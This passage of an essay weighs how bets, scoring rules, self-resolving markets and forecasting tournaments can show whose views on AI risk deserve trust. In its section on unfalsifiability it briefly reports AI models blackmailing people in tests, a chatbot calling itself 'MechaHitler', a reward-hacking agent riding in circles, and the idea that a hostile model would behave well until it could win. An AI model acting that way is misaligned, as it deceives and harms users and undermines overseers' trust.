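The same commenter pointed out that the other evidence about the two men is not independent of the bet. An onlooker who had already shifted towards Yudkowsky's view because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were better than expected should shift less in response to the Olympiad result, since all three came from rapid progress in large language models. If that progress fully explained the medals, they would give the onlooker no further reason to shift.

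The factor of 1.05 seems closer to the truth than 2 for judging the two men's overall views of AI, but a factor of 2 is reasonable for judging which of them forecasts mathematics contests better.

Christiano had also said in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to very powerful AI, would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%. The first change doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, which is again one bit, and the second is 1.2 bits.

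A plan like this also commits the forecaster to a change in the other direction. Christiano gave gold an 8% chance, so his forecast x after four years without gold had to satisfy

0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × x = 25%,

which gives x = 23.7%. Someone who would raise a forecast after a success but leave it alone after a failure is being inconsistent, however small the second change is.

Christiano had said he would make a somewhat smaller change in the same direction if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. This is what eventually happened. The 2025 models failed the hardest problem, so 40% was too high by his own rule.

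### If Simon and Ehrlich had started in 1998

Nobody wrote down probabilities for the metals wager between Simon and Ehrlich, but its result can be compared with how the same wager would have turned out in other years. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) did this in *Luck or skill*, using American price data for the five metals from 1900 to 2008. For each starting year, they calculated whether a basket of equal dollar amounts of each metal would have gained or lost value after inflation.

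| Length of the wager | Possible periods | Won by Ehrlich | Ehrlich's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 99 | 61.6% | 12.8% |
| 25 years | 84 | 59.5% | 15.0% |

Simon bet at a very good time. Of the 99 ten-year periods, 1980 to 1990 was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich, and 1998 to 2008 was the best. If they had signed the same contract in 1998, textbooks might now cite the bet as evidence that the world is running out of metal.

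Earlier studies had produced results more favorable to Simon. One found that he would have won bets on five of the ten decades of the twentieth century by large margins, as well as a single bet on the whole century. Another found that he would have won a repeat of the bet from 1990 to 2000. Kiel and colleagues object that these studies covered only some of the possible periods and left out the steep rise in commodity prices after 2000.

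The study's 99 periods are weaker evidence than they look because they overlap. The period that starts in 1980 shares nine of its ten years with the one that starts in 1981, so the data contain only ten separate decades. The study shows that one decade's result is weak evidence about scarcity, but it doesn't show that Ehrlich was right, because someone could easily win about six in ten by chance.

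Suppose Simon had a 60% chance of winning the bet in any particular decade if his theory was right, and a 40% chance if Ehrlich's was. Simon's win would then multiply the odds in favour of his theory by 1.5, which is 0.6 bits of evidence. The size of the win doesn't change this much. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight*, put the fall in the basket's real price at 36%, but metal prices swing widely for reasons that have little to do with scarcity.

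Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, goes further and argues that the two men tested the wrong thing, because a price reflects how scarce one resource is compared with others, and prices can fall while all resources are running down. If he is right, even price data from a hundred separate decades would not settle whether resources are becoming scarcer in absolute terms.

Writers have nevertheless treated the wager as strong evidence. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026) notes that people have often cited it over the decades to dismiss environmentalists as misguided doomsayers.

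### Twenty wins in a row

Simon's record might look different if he had accepted more bets. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered to bet that 15 trends would get worse between 1994 and 2004, including carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, air pollution in Asia, the number of plant and animal species and the gap between rich and poor. According to the Bet On It post *Truth Serum*, Simon refused them all because he thought they weren't really about human well-being. That is a fair objection to some of the trends, but his betting record doesn't show how he would have done on any of them.

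People choose which bets to make, and often which to talk about. Suppose someone makes ten even-money bets, wins five and mentions only those. The five wins look like five bits of evidence, or odds of 32:1, that this person can foresee outcomes, but the full record shows no skill.

Caplan avoids this problem by publishing an inventory of both open and settled bets. In *What a Bet Shows*, he calls most individual bets only marginally informative and compares them to tennis matches, which a weaker player can win by luck. He argues that a betting record is more like a tennis ranking, and that someone who wins 14 bets out of 14 almost certainly has better knowledge and judgement than other people.

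By January 2020 Caplan had won 20 out of 20 bets. A fellow Econlib blogger noted that the chance of calling 20 coin tosses correctly is less than one in a million. Among tens of millions of investors, a few dozen would do this by luck, and newspapers would write about them. Far fewer intellectuals publish their bets, so this kind of luck can't explain Caplan's record.

Choosing easy bets can explain much more of a run of 20 straight wins. The table shows how likely an ordinary sensible person would be to win all 20 by taking the same side of the same bets.

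| Chance of winning each bet | Chance of winning all 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |

Some of Caplan's bets were safer than any in the table. In one, listed in *My Complete Bet* (Caplan 2010), he staked $200 to win $1 that Ron Paul would not be the next American president. The odds implied a 99.5% chance that Caplan would win, so even somebody with perfect foresight would gain only 0.007 bits over them. Twenty such wins would add up to about a seventh of a bit.

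Most of Caplan's bets were at even odds, but that only means someone was willing to accept those odds. While the field was still crowded, one opponent bet at even odds that Ted Cruz would win the Republican nomination. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, credits Caplan with good judgement about "what pitches to swing at". People bring him strong, unrealistic opinions, and he turns them into bets. Readers of the blog added that he has never said how many bets he turned down, and that opponents will accept bad terms when the stake is only $20 and they want to make a point.

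The blog also points out that he had some luck. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 1 January 2020, and he won because Britain didn't leave until the end of that January.

Caplan's explanation in *Why I Think I Win My Bets* fits this description. He starts from long-run averages and treats the latest news as a distraction. When he notices someone taking an exaggeration literally, he rushes to offer a bet. He especially looks for thinkers who say that this time is different.

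Caplan is skilled at spotting overconfident people in fairly normal times, and anyone he offers a bet has good reason to think twice before accepting. But he would have won the same 20 bets whether AI transforms the economy in 2035 or never does, so the likelihood ratio between those two views is about 1, and his record is almost no evidence for either. After his 21st win, he conceded at Econlib that his "superior sagacity" had not let him foresee the pandemic.

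His exam bet with Barnett is more informative about AI than all those wins. Caplan used the same method for this bet, and his stated expectations gave AI roughly an 11% chance of getting enough As, while Barnett had to put that chance above 50% to accept even odds. If Caplan loses, as he now expects, the result will favour Barnett's view by a ratio of at least 4.5, or 2.2 bits. That is evidence about how quickly AI improves at exams, and only a fraction of it carries over to AI's effect on the economy.

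### Rival views that agree until late

A bet can't help two people judge which of their theories is right if both theories give the same probability to every event that could settle a bet in time to be useful. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for each event, and the combined ratio stays 1 however many bets they make. Yudkowsky and Christiano came close to this position when they looked for something to bet on.

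Yudkowsky thought some events were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on this, but had trouble saying when Yudkowsky would win. He suggested Yudkowsky could win once the end looked too close for another four years of progress, for example if a year of 50% growth came straight after a year of less than 10%. He found it unsatisfying that nobody would pay out until right before the end. He also doubted that a bet could ever refute a worldview, since in his experience worldviews are rarely "falsified so much as modestly undermined".

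Critics of the pessimists draw a harsher conclusion in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI and none about the systems that come before it. They don't demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. All three critics founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work.

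Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is the behaviour of existing AI. In November 2025, they wrote that millions of people use it every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of a chatbot's real aims, because its makers trained it to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could also be plotting to poison everybody, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

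The cookie example works for a different reason from the one they give. People eat the cookies because they know from long experience that very few colleagues are poisoners. The cookies themselves are almost no evidence either way, since a poisoner and a generous colleague would both bring them. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent AI, and the two sides disagree about what to assume without it.

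S.K. argues in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model with hostile aims would gain nothing by trying. If hostile and harmless models would both behave well 95% to 99% of the time at this stage, good behaviour multiplies the odds that a model is harmless by at most 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Good behaviour would be much stronger evidence if models had a real chance of succeeding, but by then misjudging one could be fatal.

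Bad behaviour by AI systems has not settled the argument either. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases such as Anthropic's Claude blackmailing people in tests and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and say these fit their theory of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues think the same cases look distinctly human, since Hitler was human. Neither side had published probabilities for such behaviour beforehand, so no one can calculate the ratio, and both sides can claim the cases as support.

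A correct prediction supports neither of two rival views over the other if both imply it. Some people credit Yudkowsky with foreseeing that AI systems would exploit flaws in the goals their makers set. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* pointed to a 1998 paper in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle towards a target. They rewarded it for moving closer but didn't punish it for moving away, so it rode in circles. Specialists already expected such failures, whether or not they thought AI would end the world.

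The charge of unfalsifiability also applies to the optimists. If the optimistic and pessimistic theories both predict helpful chatbots, rapid progress and occasional embarrassing failures until superintelligence arrives, then evidence from before that date can't favor either one. Rejecting only the pessimistic theory for this reason would be odd.

Yudkowsky has argued that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it, and this is true of some things. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour. Physicists know this, though, because they have watched enormous numbers of atoms decay. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will appear in the sky next month. People who are very confident about the end of a process can usually make at least some unusual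 predictions about the middle, and the pessimists have made few that their opponents rejected at the time.

This is a good reason to distrust a 95% forecast of doom, but a poor reason to lower it to 0.1%. The forum post *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* takes roughly this position. It agrees with the essay that predictions of doom need a theory backed by evidence, and it expresses doubt about high probabilities, but it treats the mere variety of the pessimists' arguments as little reason to worry less.

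In the forum comments, Grilo also proposed a bet to one of the essay's critics. Grilo would pay the critic $1,000 immediately, and if the critic lost, they would repay $2,000 at the end of 2034, increased in line with global shares. Grilo guessed a 25% chance that the critic would fail to repay for reasons unrelated to transformative AI, and put the chance of human extinction this century at much less than 1%. With those numbers, the repayment would mainly test the critic's reliability. The critic was interested but put off the decision.

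### What a quiet year shows

Everyone can observe that doom has not happened yet, and this bears directly on predictions of doom. How much it should count against a theory depends on how likely doom was to have happened by now if the theory were true. Sceptics sometimes treat it as a refutation, and pessimists sometimes treat it as no evidence at all.

Suppose one theory, early doom, gives a 30% chance of doom each year, and another, safety, gives none. A year without doom has a probability of 70% on the first theory and 100% on the second, so it multiplies the odds of early doom against safety by 0.7, which is about half a bit of evidence. For a theory of late doom, with a 1% chance each year, the factor is 0.99, or about a seventieth of a bit. The table starts with a 20% belief in one theory of doom and 80% in safety.

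| Theory of doom | Chance of doom each year | Belief after one quiet year | Belief after five quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | 14.9% | 4.0% |
| Late | 1% | 19.8% | 19.2% |

The odds of the early theory halve after about two quiet years, and those of the late theory after about 69. Quiet years before 2060 do not lower the odds of a theory on which nothing dangerous can happen until then.

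Colbourn's bet with Grilo falls between these cases. Colbourn put the chance that no one will be alive in January 2028 at about 48%, and Grilo put it at practically zero. If people are still alive then, the odds of Colbourn's forecast against Grilo's will be multiplied by 0.52, which is just under one bit of evidence. An onlooker who had found the two forecasts equally plausible should then give Colbourn's a 34% chance of being the better one, a much smaller change than the €20,000 repayment will seem to justify.

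The median forecast among the worried participants in the 2023 project was a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100. If the risk is about 0.3% a year, ten years without a catastrophe would provide only 0.04 bits of evidence against that forecast, less than a single bet like the one on the Olympiad provides on average.

The philosopher John Leslie's story of the firing squad suggests that some people go too far when they discount even these small amounts because nobody could have observed the opposite result. If fifty marksmen all miss a prisoner, the prisoner could not have observed being hit, but still has an excellent reason to think that they meant to miss.

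When years pass quietly, pessimists often move their predicted date of doom back. Some movement is correct, though critics call it cheating. Suppose somebody starts with 10% on early doom, 10% on late doom and 80% on safety. After five quiet years, these become 1.8%, 10.4% and 87.7%. Late doom now makes up most of the remaining probability of doom, so the expected date should move back, but the total has also fallen from 20% to about 12%. A pessimist who changes the date and keeps the total at 20% has ignored the evidence of those five years.

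## Can a forecast be scored if nobody will ever see the outcome?

Onlookers can use Bayes' rule to compare two forecasts only once they know what happened, and they may never know AI's long-run outcome. A forecast for 2100 can be scored eventually, but too late to help anyone decide whom to trust now. A forecast of extinction can be scored only if people survive. Even if an event happens publicly, people could still disagree about its cause, as two well-known scientists found when they bet on a biological disaster.

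### A disaster with a disputed cause

In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties had to occur within a six-month period that started no later than 31 December 2020. By "bioerror" Rees meant an accident with the same effect as a terror attack.

COVID-19 killed more than a million people in the second half of 2020, so the number of casualties is not in doubt. Rees's claim depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory or passed to people from animals. In 2021 UnHerd reported that the bet's period had ended without a settlement, and Rees and Pinker discussed in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* whether it was time to decide a winner. The science writer Matt Ridley expected Rees to pay but thought this would probably be the wrong result.

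Rees and Pinker agreed on a clear number and date, but the cause was always going to be harder to settle. A bet on a catastrophe "caused by AI" has the same weakness. If a new disease killed millions of people in 2031, investigators might never establish whether its makers had used an AI model.

One way to settle such a fact is to hire judges. Rootclaim, a company that estimates the probability of disputed claims, had concluded that COVID-19 most likely came from a laboratory, and its founder, Saar Wilf, offered to stake $100,000 on a debate about it. Peter Miller accepted, and the two sides agreed on two judges with scientific training and argued before them at length on video. In early 2024 both judges decided for a natural origin, so Miller won. Rootclaim disagreed with the verdict.

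A debate like this settles who gets the money, even if it doesn't settle the fact. But it also changes what the bettors are forecasting. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the virus came from a laboratory and thinks judges get such questions right 70% of the time. Their chance of winning is

0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 62%.

At odds that imply 75%, this person should turn the bet down, although they believe the claim more strongly than the odds require.

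The judges could instead state a probability, and the bettors could divide the stakes accordingly. If the judges put a laboratory accident at 30%, Rees would get $120 of the $400 and Pinker $280. Several methods for scoring long-run forecasts similarly pay people according to somebody else's estimate, because nobody can supply the outcome.

### Predicting the other team

Reciprocal scoring compares each forecast with other people's forecasts when the outcome can't be observed. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that divides skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate and pays each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median.

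They illustrate the incentives with three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. They win a prize only if all three give the same number, but any of the numbers will do, including zero. Now suppose Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious work, and that anyone who does it will arrive at 500 million. Then they can't win with any other answer, so they have to do the work too.

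Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. This requires forecasters to expect other careful people to reach the same conclusion, but in the argument about AI, many expect them to reach a different one.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of doom is 20% but expects the other team's median to be 1%. If the penalty is the squared distance in percentage points, she expects a penalty of 19² = 361 for answering honestly and none for answering 1%. Karger and colleagues assume that forecasters also care about the truth for its own sake. If she gives the truth and the prize equal weight, her best answer is 10.5%, halfway between her own belief and her prediction of the median.

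Private knowledge causes a similar problem, because a forecaster gains nothing by using information that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Large teams help less with information that only a few employees of an AI company have. If each person has a 0.1% chance of finding it, all 50 will miss it 95% of the time.

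The method did well in its first large test. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups. They told the first group that bonuses would go to the people closest to the actual outcomes, the second that bonuses would go to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third that winners would be drawn by lot. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group scored on outcomes did slightly better than the group scored against the panel.

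However, the superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize based on the actual outcomes, so the other participants were predicting the forecasts of people who had a reason to get the facts right. For a question about 2100, neither the panel nor the people predicting its forecasts have that reason.

A second study came closer to the problem of forecasts that nobody can score. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how 13 policies or bundles of policies would change the total. Nobody can check what a mask mandate would have done if the government had imposed one. The teams still ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Of the 19 people who answered a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed.

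The teams agreed with each other, but they shared an error. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the country had passed 300,000 by the end of September. If the other team's median for 2020 was 280,000, someone who correctly forecast 379,000 would have missed the scoring target by 99,000, while someone who forecast 280,000 would have scored perfectly.

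### Answers more common than expected

The psychologist Drazen Prelec had proposed a different approach in 2004, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents choose an answer and also predict how many others will choose each one. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

points = ln(actual share / average predicted share).

The average here is a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together and takes a root. Suppose researchers ask AI specialists whether the chance of doom by 2100 is above 10%, with these results:

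| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 20% | +0.41 |
| No | 70% | 80% | −0.13 |

Respondents also score higher the more accurately they predict the share of "yes" answers. If 30% say "yes", a respondent who predicted 30% loses no points, one who predicted 25% loses 0.006 and one who predicted 10% loses 0.15.

Prelec's method rewards honesty because people can treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who has seen evidence that AI is dangerous should expect more people to have seen it than someone who hasn't would. They will therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the group as a whole predicts, and people who believe "no" can reason the same way about their own answer. In theory, a sincere answer then has the best expected score if others are sincere too. Frank and colleagues later found that the method made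 people more honest in online surveys.

The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same prior beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. That is a poor description of the dispute between Yudkowsky and his critics at Mechanize, who disagree about what to assume before anyone has experience with superintelligence.

The method also measures whether people are sincere, not whether they are right. If everyone wrongly answers "no" and predicts that everyone will, each answer scores ln(1) = 0, so nobody is penalized for the mistake.

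A forecaster's score can depend more on judging other people correctly than on judging AI correctly. In their 2025 article on a forecasting tournament, Karger and colleagues report that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range risk forecasts. If such errors raised the average predicted share of "yes" from 20% to 40%, a "yes" answer would lose 0.29 points instead of gaining 0.41, even though the danger from AI and the number of people who believed in it were the same.

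### A market that ends at random

A market can also produce its own settlement price. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds one and leaves. After each forecast, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last forecast serves as the outcome, and the market pays most of the earlier forecasters according to how much closer they moved it to that forecast.

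If someone moves the forecast from q to p and the last forecast is r, the payment is proportional to

r × ln(p/q) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

At a scale of $1,000, a person who moves a forecast of doom from 10% to 20% would receive:

| Last forecast | Payment |
|---|---|
| 40% | $207 |
| 25% | $85 |
| 10% | −$37 |

The market can close within a week, even if the question concerns 2100, so participants can collect and spend their money whatever happens later. The market can also use ordinary contracts, with each "yes" contract paying 25 cents if the last forecast is 25%.

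The last forecast can substitute for the true outcome because whoever makes it has seen all the other forecasts and has evidence of their own. But earlier participants might exaggerate to sway it. To prevent this, the final few participants receive a flat fee, and each of the others is scored against a forecaster far enough after them that their influence has mostly faded.

The number of people needed in between depends on how good their evidence is. Suppose each person has a clue that points the right way 70% of the time. By Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, 45 later clues are enough to bring the final forecast that a participant expects to within one percentage point of what that participant believes. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, it takes 149. Evidence about the end of the century is probably weaker still.

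The proof also requires the clues to be independent given the true answer. Suppose the market starts at 10%, or odds of 1:9, and five people each report evidence that doubles the odds. If they had separate evidence, the forecast should rise to 32:9, or 78%. If all five had read the same report, it should rise only to 2:9, or 18%. If the market counted that report five times, it would close near 78% and pay the participants for moving it there. This is a serious weakness because most people who forecast AI's long-run effects read many of the same papers and blogs.

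Such a market can also be stable when people don't forecast honestly. If everybody repeats the opening forecast, nobody improves on it, so everybody earns zero. They would do better on average if they all forecast honestly, but one person can't make the others switch. Srinivasan and colleagues left testing with real people to later work, and experiments with related methods have had mixed results.

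### The tournament of 2022

The one large trial of reciprocal scoring on AI's long-run outcome is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. They made forecasts individually, then refined them in teams.

The institute paid for accuracy on questions it could check by 2030. For later years, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. They earned a reciprocal score for those predictions. The institute also awarded prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

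Unlike in the 2021 design, participants were scored on how well they predicted others' forecasts, not on their own, so someone who expected to be in a minority could say so without losing money. But the reciprocal score didn't directly reward a careful forecast of AI risk, though making one might help participants guess what others would conclude.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and any fall in the population below 5,000 counted as extinction.

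| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2050 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 12% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores | 1.82% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| AI experts with the best reciprocal scores | 3% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Sceptics argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. Others replied that it might have many methods, from engineered diseases to attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

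People who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave much lower forecasts of extinction. If that skill carries over to predicting the world, their figures deserve more weight. But the superforecasters' higher reciprocal scores may reflect familiarity with each other's views. Their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with each other, and they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. Only five AI experts were in the top fifth, so the 0.24% is the median of five forecasts.

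Part of the disagreement was about timing. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The table includes only people who answered this later survey.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

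The experts were still more worried when both groups assumed AGI, but the ratio fell sharply when the deadline moved to 2200. The later questions did not require AI to be the cause, so some of the increase may come from other dangers.

The two groups also agreed more about what to do than their forecasts suggest. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, both gave AI the largest share.

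### Why so few people changed their minds

Participants argued for four months, with money offered for persuasive writing, but the gap barely narrowed. In the comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, several participants blamed the format. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and got no feedback for more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the question. Their team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted calls to find the source of disagreements, which written comments rarely revealed.

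A better format would probably not have been enough, since the eight-week project in 2023 included video calls and ended the same way. Who took part may matter more. About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to one commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk, even compared with other experts.

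Forecasts of very small probabilities can also depend on the format of the answer. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants. But even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

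### The first results

By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. On AI, both groups had expected too little, and the superforecasters had expected less. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
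| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results all depended on the same progress in language models, as the settled milestone bets did, so they are not independent. If they were, together they would favour the experts' forecasts by a factor of about 65, or six bits. A single row of the table favours the experts by a factor between 2.2 and 3.7, or one to two bits.

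Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. Experts who expected rapid progress in green technology were further off than the superforecasters. In 2024, for example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

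The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on any of the long-run risks. This weakens the case for preferring the low forecasts of people with high reciprocal scores, since the people who were most accurate about actual events were not clearly less worried than the rest.

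More questions will settle in 2030. One depends solely on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, says that AGI exists. The experts gave a 9% chance that he would say yes by then, and the superforecasters gave 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of nine, or 3.2 bits, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of 0.99/0.91, or about an eighth of a bit.

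### Questions chosen to divide the camps

Most of the tournament's short-run questions were not designed to reveal who was right about doom. In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Tetlock (2022) had suggested also scoring forecasters on their judgments of how revealing a question is. In its 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the eleven worriers and eleven sceptics to look for questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would, on average, change the participants' forecasts for 2100 the most.

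A made-up indicator shows how this works. The worriers start at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%:

| Group | Chance of the indicator | Forecast of doom if it happens | Forecast of doom if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worriers | 25% | 32% | 16% |
| Sceptics | 10% | 0.30% | 0.10% |

Neither group expects its own forecast to change on average. For the worriers, 0.25 × 32% + 0.75 × 16% = 20%, and the same calculation with the sceptics' figures gives 0.12%. But each group expects the other's forecast to move towards its own. The sceptics think the indicator probably won't appear, and on their probabilities the worriers' forecast will fall to 17.6% on average. If the indicator does appear, both groups become more worried and the gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 32.

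The best questions the participants found were not much more decisive. In its full report, the institute estimated that one of the strongest would narrow the gap by about 5%, or one percentage point out of 20. The two camps were much closer on a wider range of harms over the next thousand years. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery in that time, and the median worrier saw 40%.

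## What does it show when someone bets, bets little, or refuses?

Scoring rules and self-resolving markets work only for people who agree to take part. Most people who make confident claims about AI never enter a tournament, so listeners judge them by whether they bet, how much they stake and which offers they turn down. Listeners who do this assume that people reveal what they really believe when money is at stake.

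### Paying people to be accurate

Political scientists have tested this assumption on facts that Democrats and Republicans disagree about. American unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, mostly under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. In a 1988 survey, more than 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, compared with about 30% of strong Democrats. The Democrats who didn't say so may have believed their answer or been unwilling to credit Reagan.

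In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tried to separate these explanations by paying people. They asked two national samples, 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008, five questions each about economic facts such as the unemployment rate and the size of the federal debt. A randomly chosen group earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. In 2008 another group read a message saying that accurate answers were "really important" but received no money for them. The bias in the table is the percentage of answers that erred in favour of the respondent's own party, minus the percentage that erred against it.

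| Group | Correct answers | Bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Both years, no incentive | 32.3% | 11.5 |
| Both years, paid | 36.5% | 6.1 |
| 2008, no incentive | 33.2% | 9.9 |
| 2008, paid | 35.7% | 3.8 |
| 2008, unpaid appeal | 33.5% | 3.4 |

Payment removed almost half of the bias, and in 2008 simply asking people to be accurate worked about as well. Neither made a difference to people who knew little about politics, probably because they didn't know a better answer.

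Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) ran similar experiments in 2008 and 2012, reported in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. Payment reduced the gap between the parties by slightly more than half. In the second experiment they also paid people for admitting that they didn't know, and the gap shrank further, apparently because some partisans had been guessing in their party's favour.

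Later work has found smaller effects. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* describes Matthew Graham's reanalysis of 44 American studies. On average, the parties' answers differed by 19% of the scale without any incentive and by 14% with one. Payment removed about a third of the gap, while unpaid appeals had much less effect than in 2008. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* describes an experiment by Erik Peterson and colleagues in which payment reduced the divide only slightly. People who could earn money for correct answers were also as likely as others to choose a partisan news source.

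Researchers still disagree about what the remaining gap means. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, consider the evidence for deliberate insincerity limited. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a 2019 review, concludes that the gap often doesn't come from sincere, considered beliefs, but that its cause is hard to determine. Both could be right, because some respondents may be guessing in their party's favor, which is neither lying nor stating a considered belief.

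### Does the money have to be real?

Many economists expected markets to forecast better when traders risk their own money. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared two exchanges on 208 American football games in autumn 2003. Traders on TradeSports bet an average of $7,530 in real money on each contract. On NewsFutures, about 100 people per game traded play money, and those with the most could use it to bid for a few prizes worth hundreds of dollars.

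| | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of the favourite | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Favourites that won | 65.9% | 66.8% |
| Average error (lower is better) | 0.439 | 0.436 |

The difference in error, 0.003, is far smaller than its standard error of 0.016, so there was no detectable difference in accuracy between the two markets, though 208 games are too few to rule out a modest advantage for either. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that real money gives people more reason to look for information, while play money gives more influence to people who forecast well. Good forecasters have more influence in a play-money market because traders on NewsFutures could get rich only by being right often, whereas a rich trader on TradeSports might have inherited the money.

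That advantage depends on frequent results. Football traders find out every week who was right, so good forecasters soon have more to bet with. Traders in a play-money market on AI in 2100 have no such results to learn from. NewsFutures traders could also look up real-money odds elsewhere, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without those odds.

### From facts to forecasts

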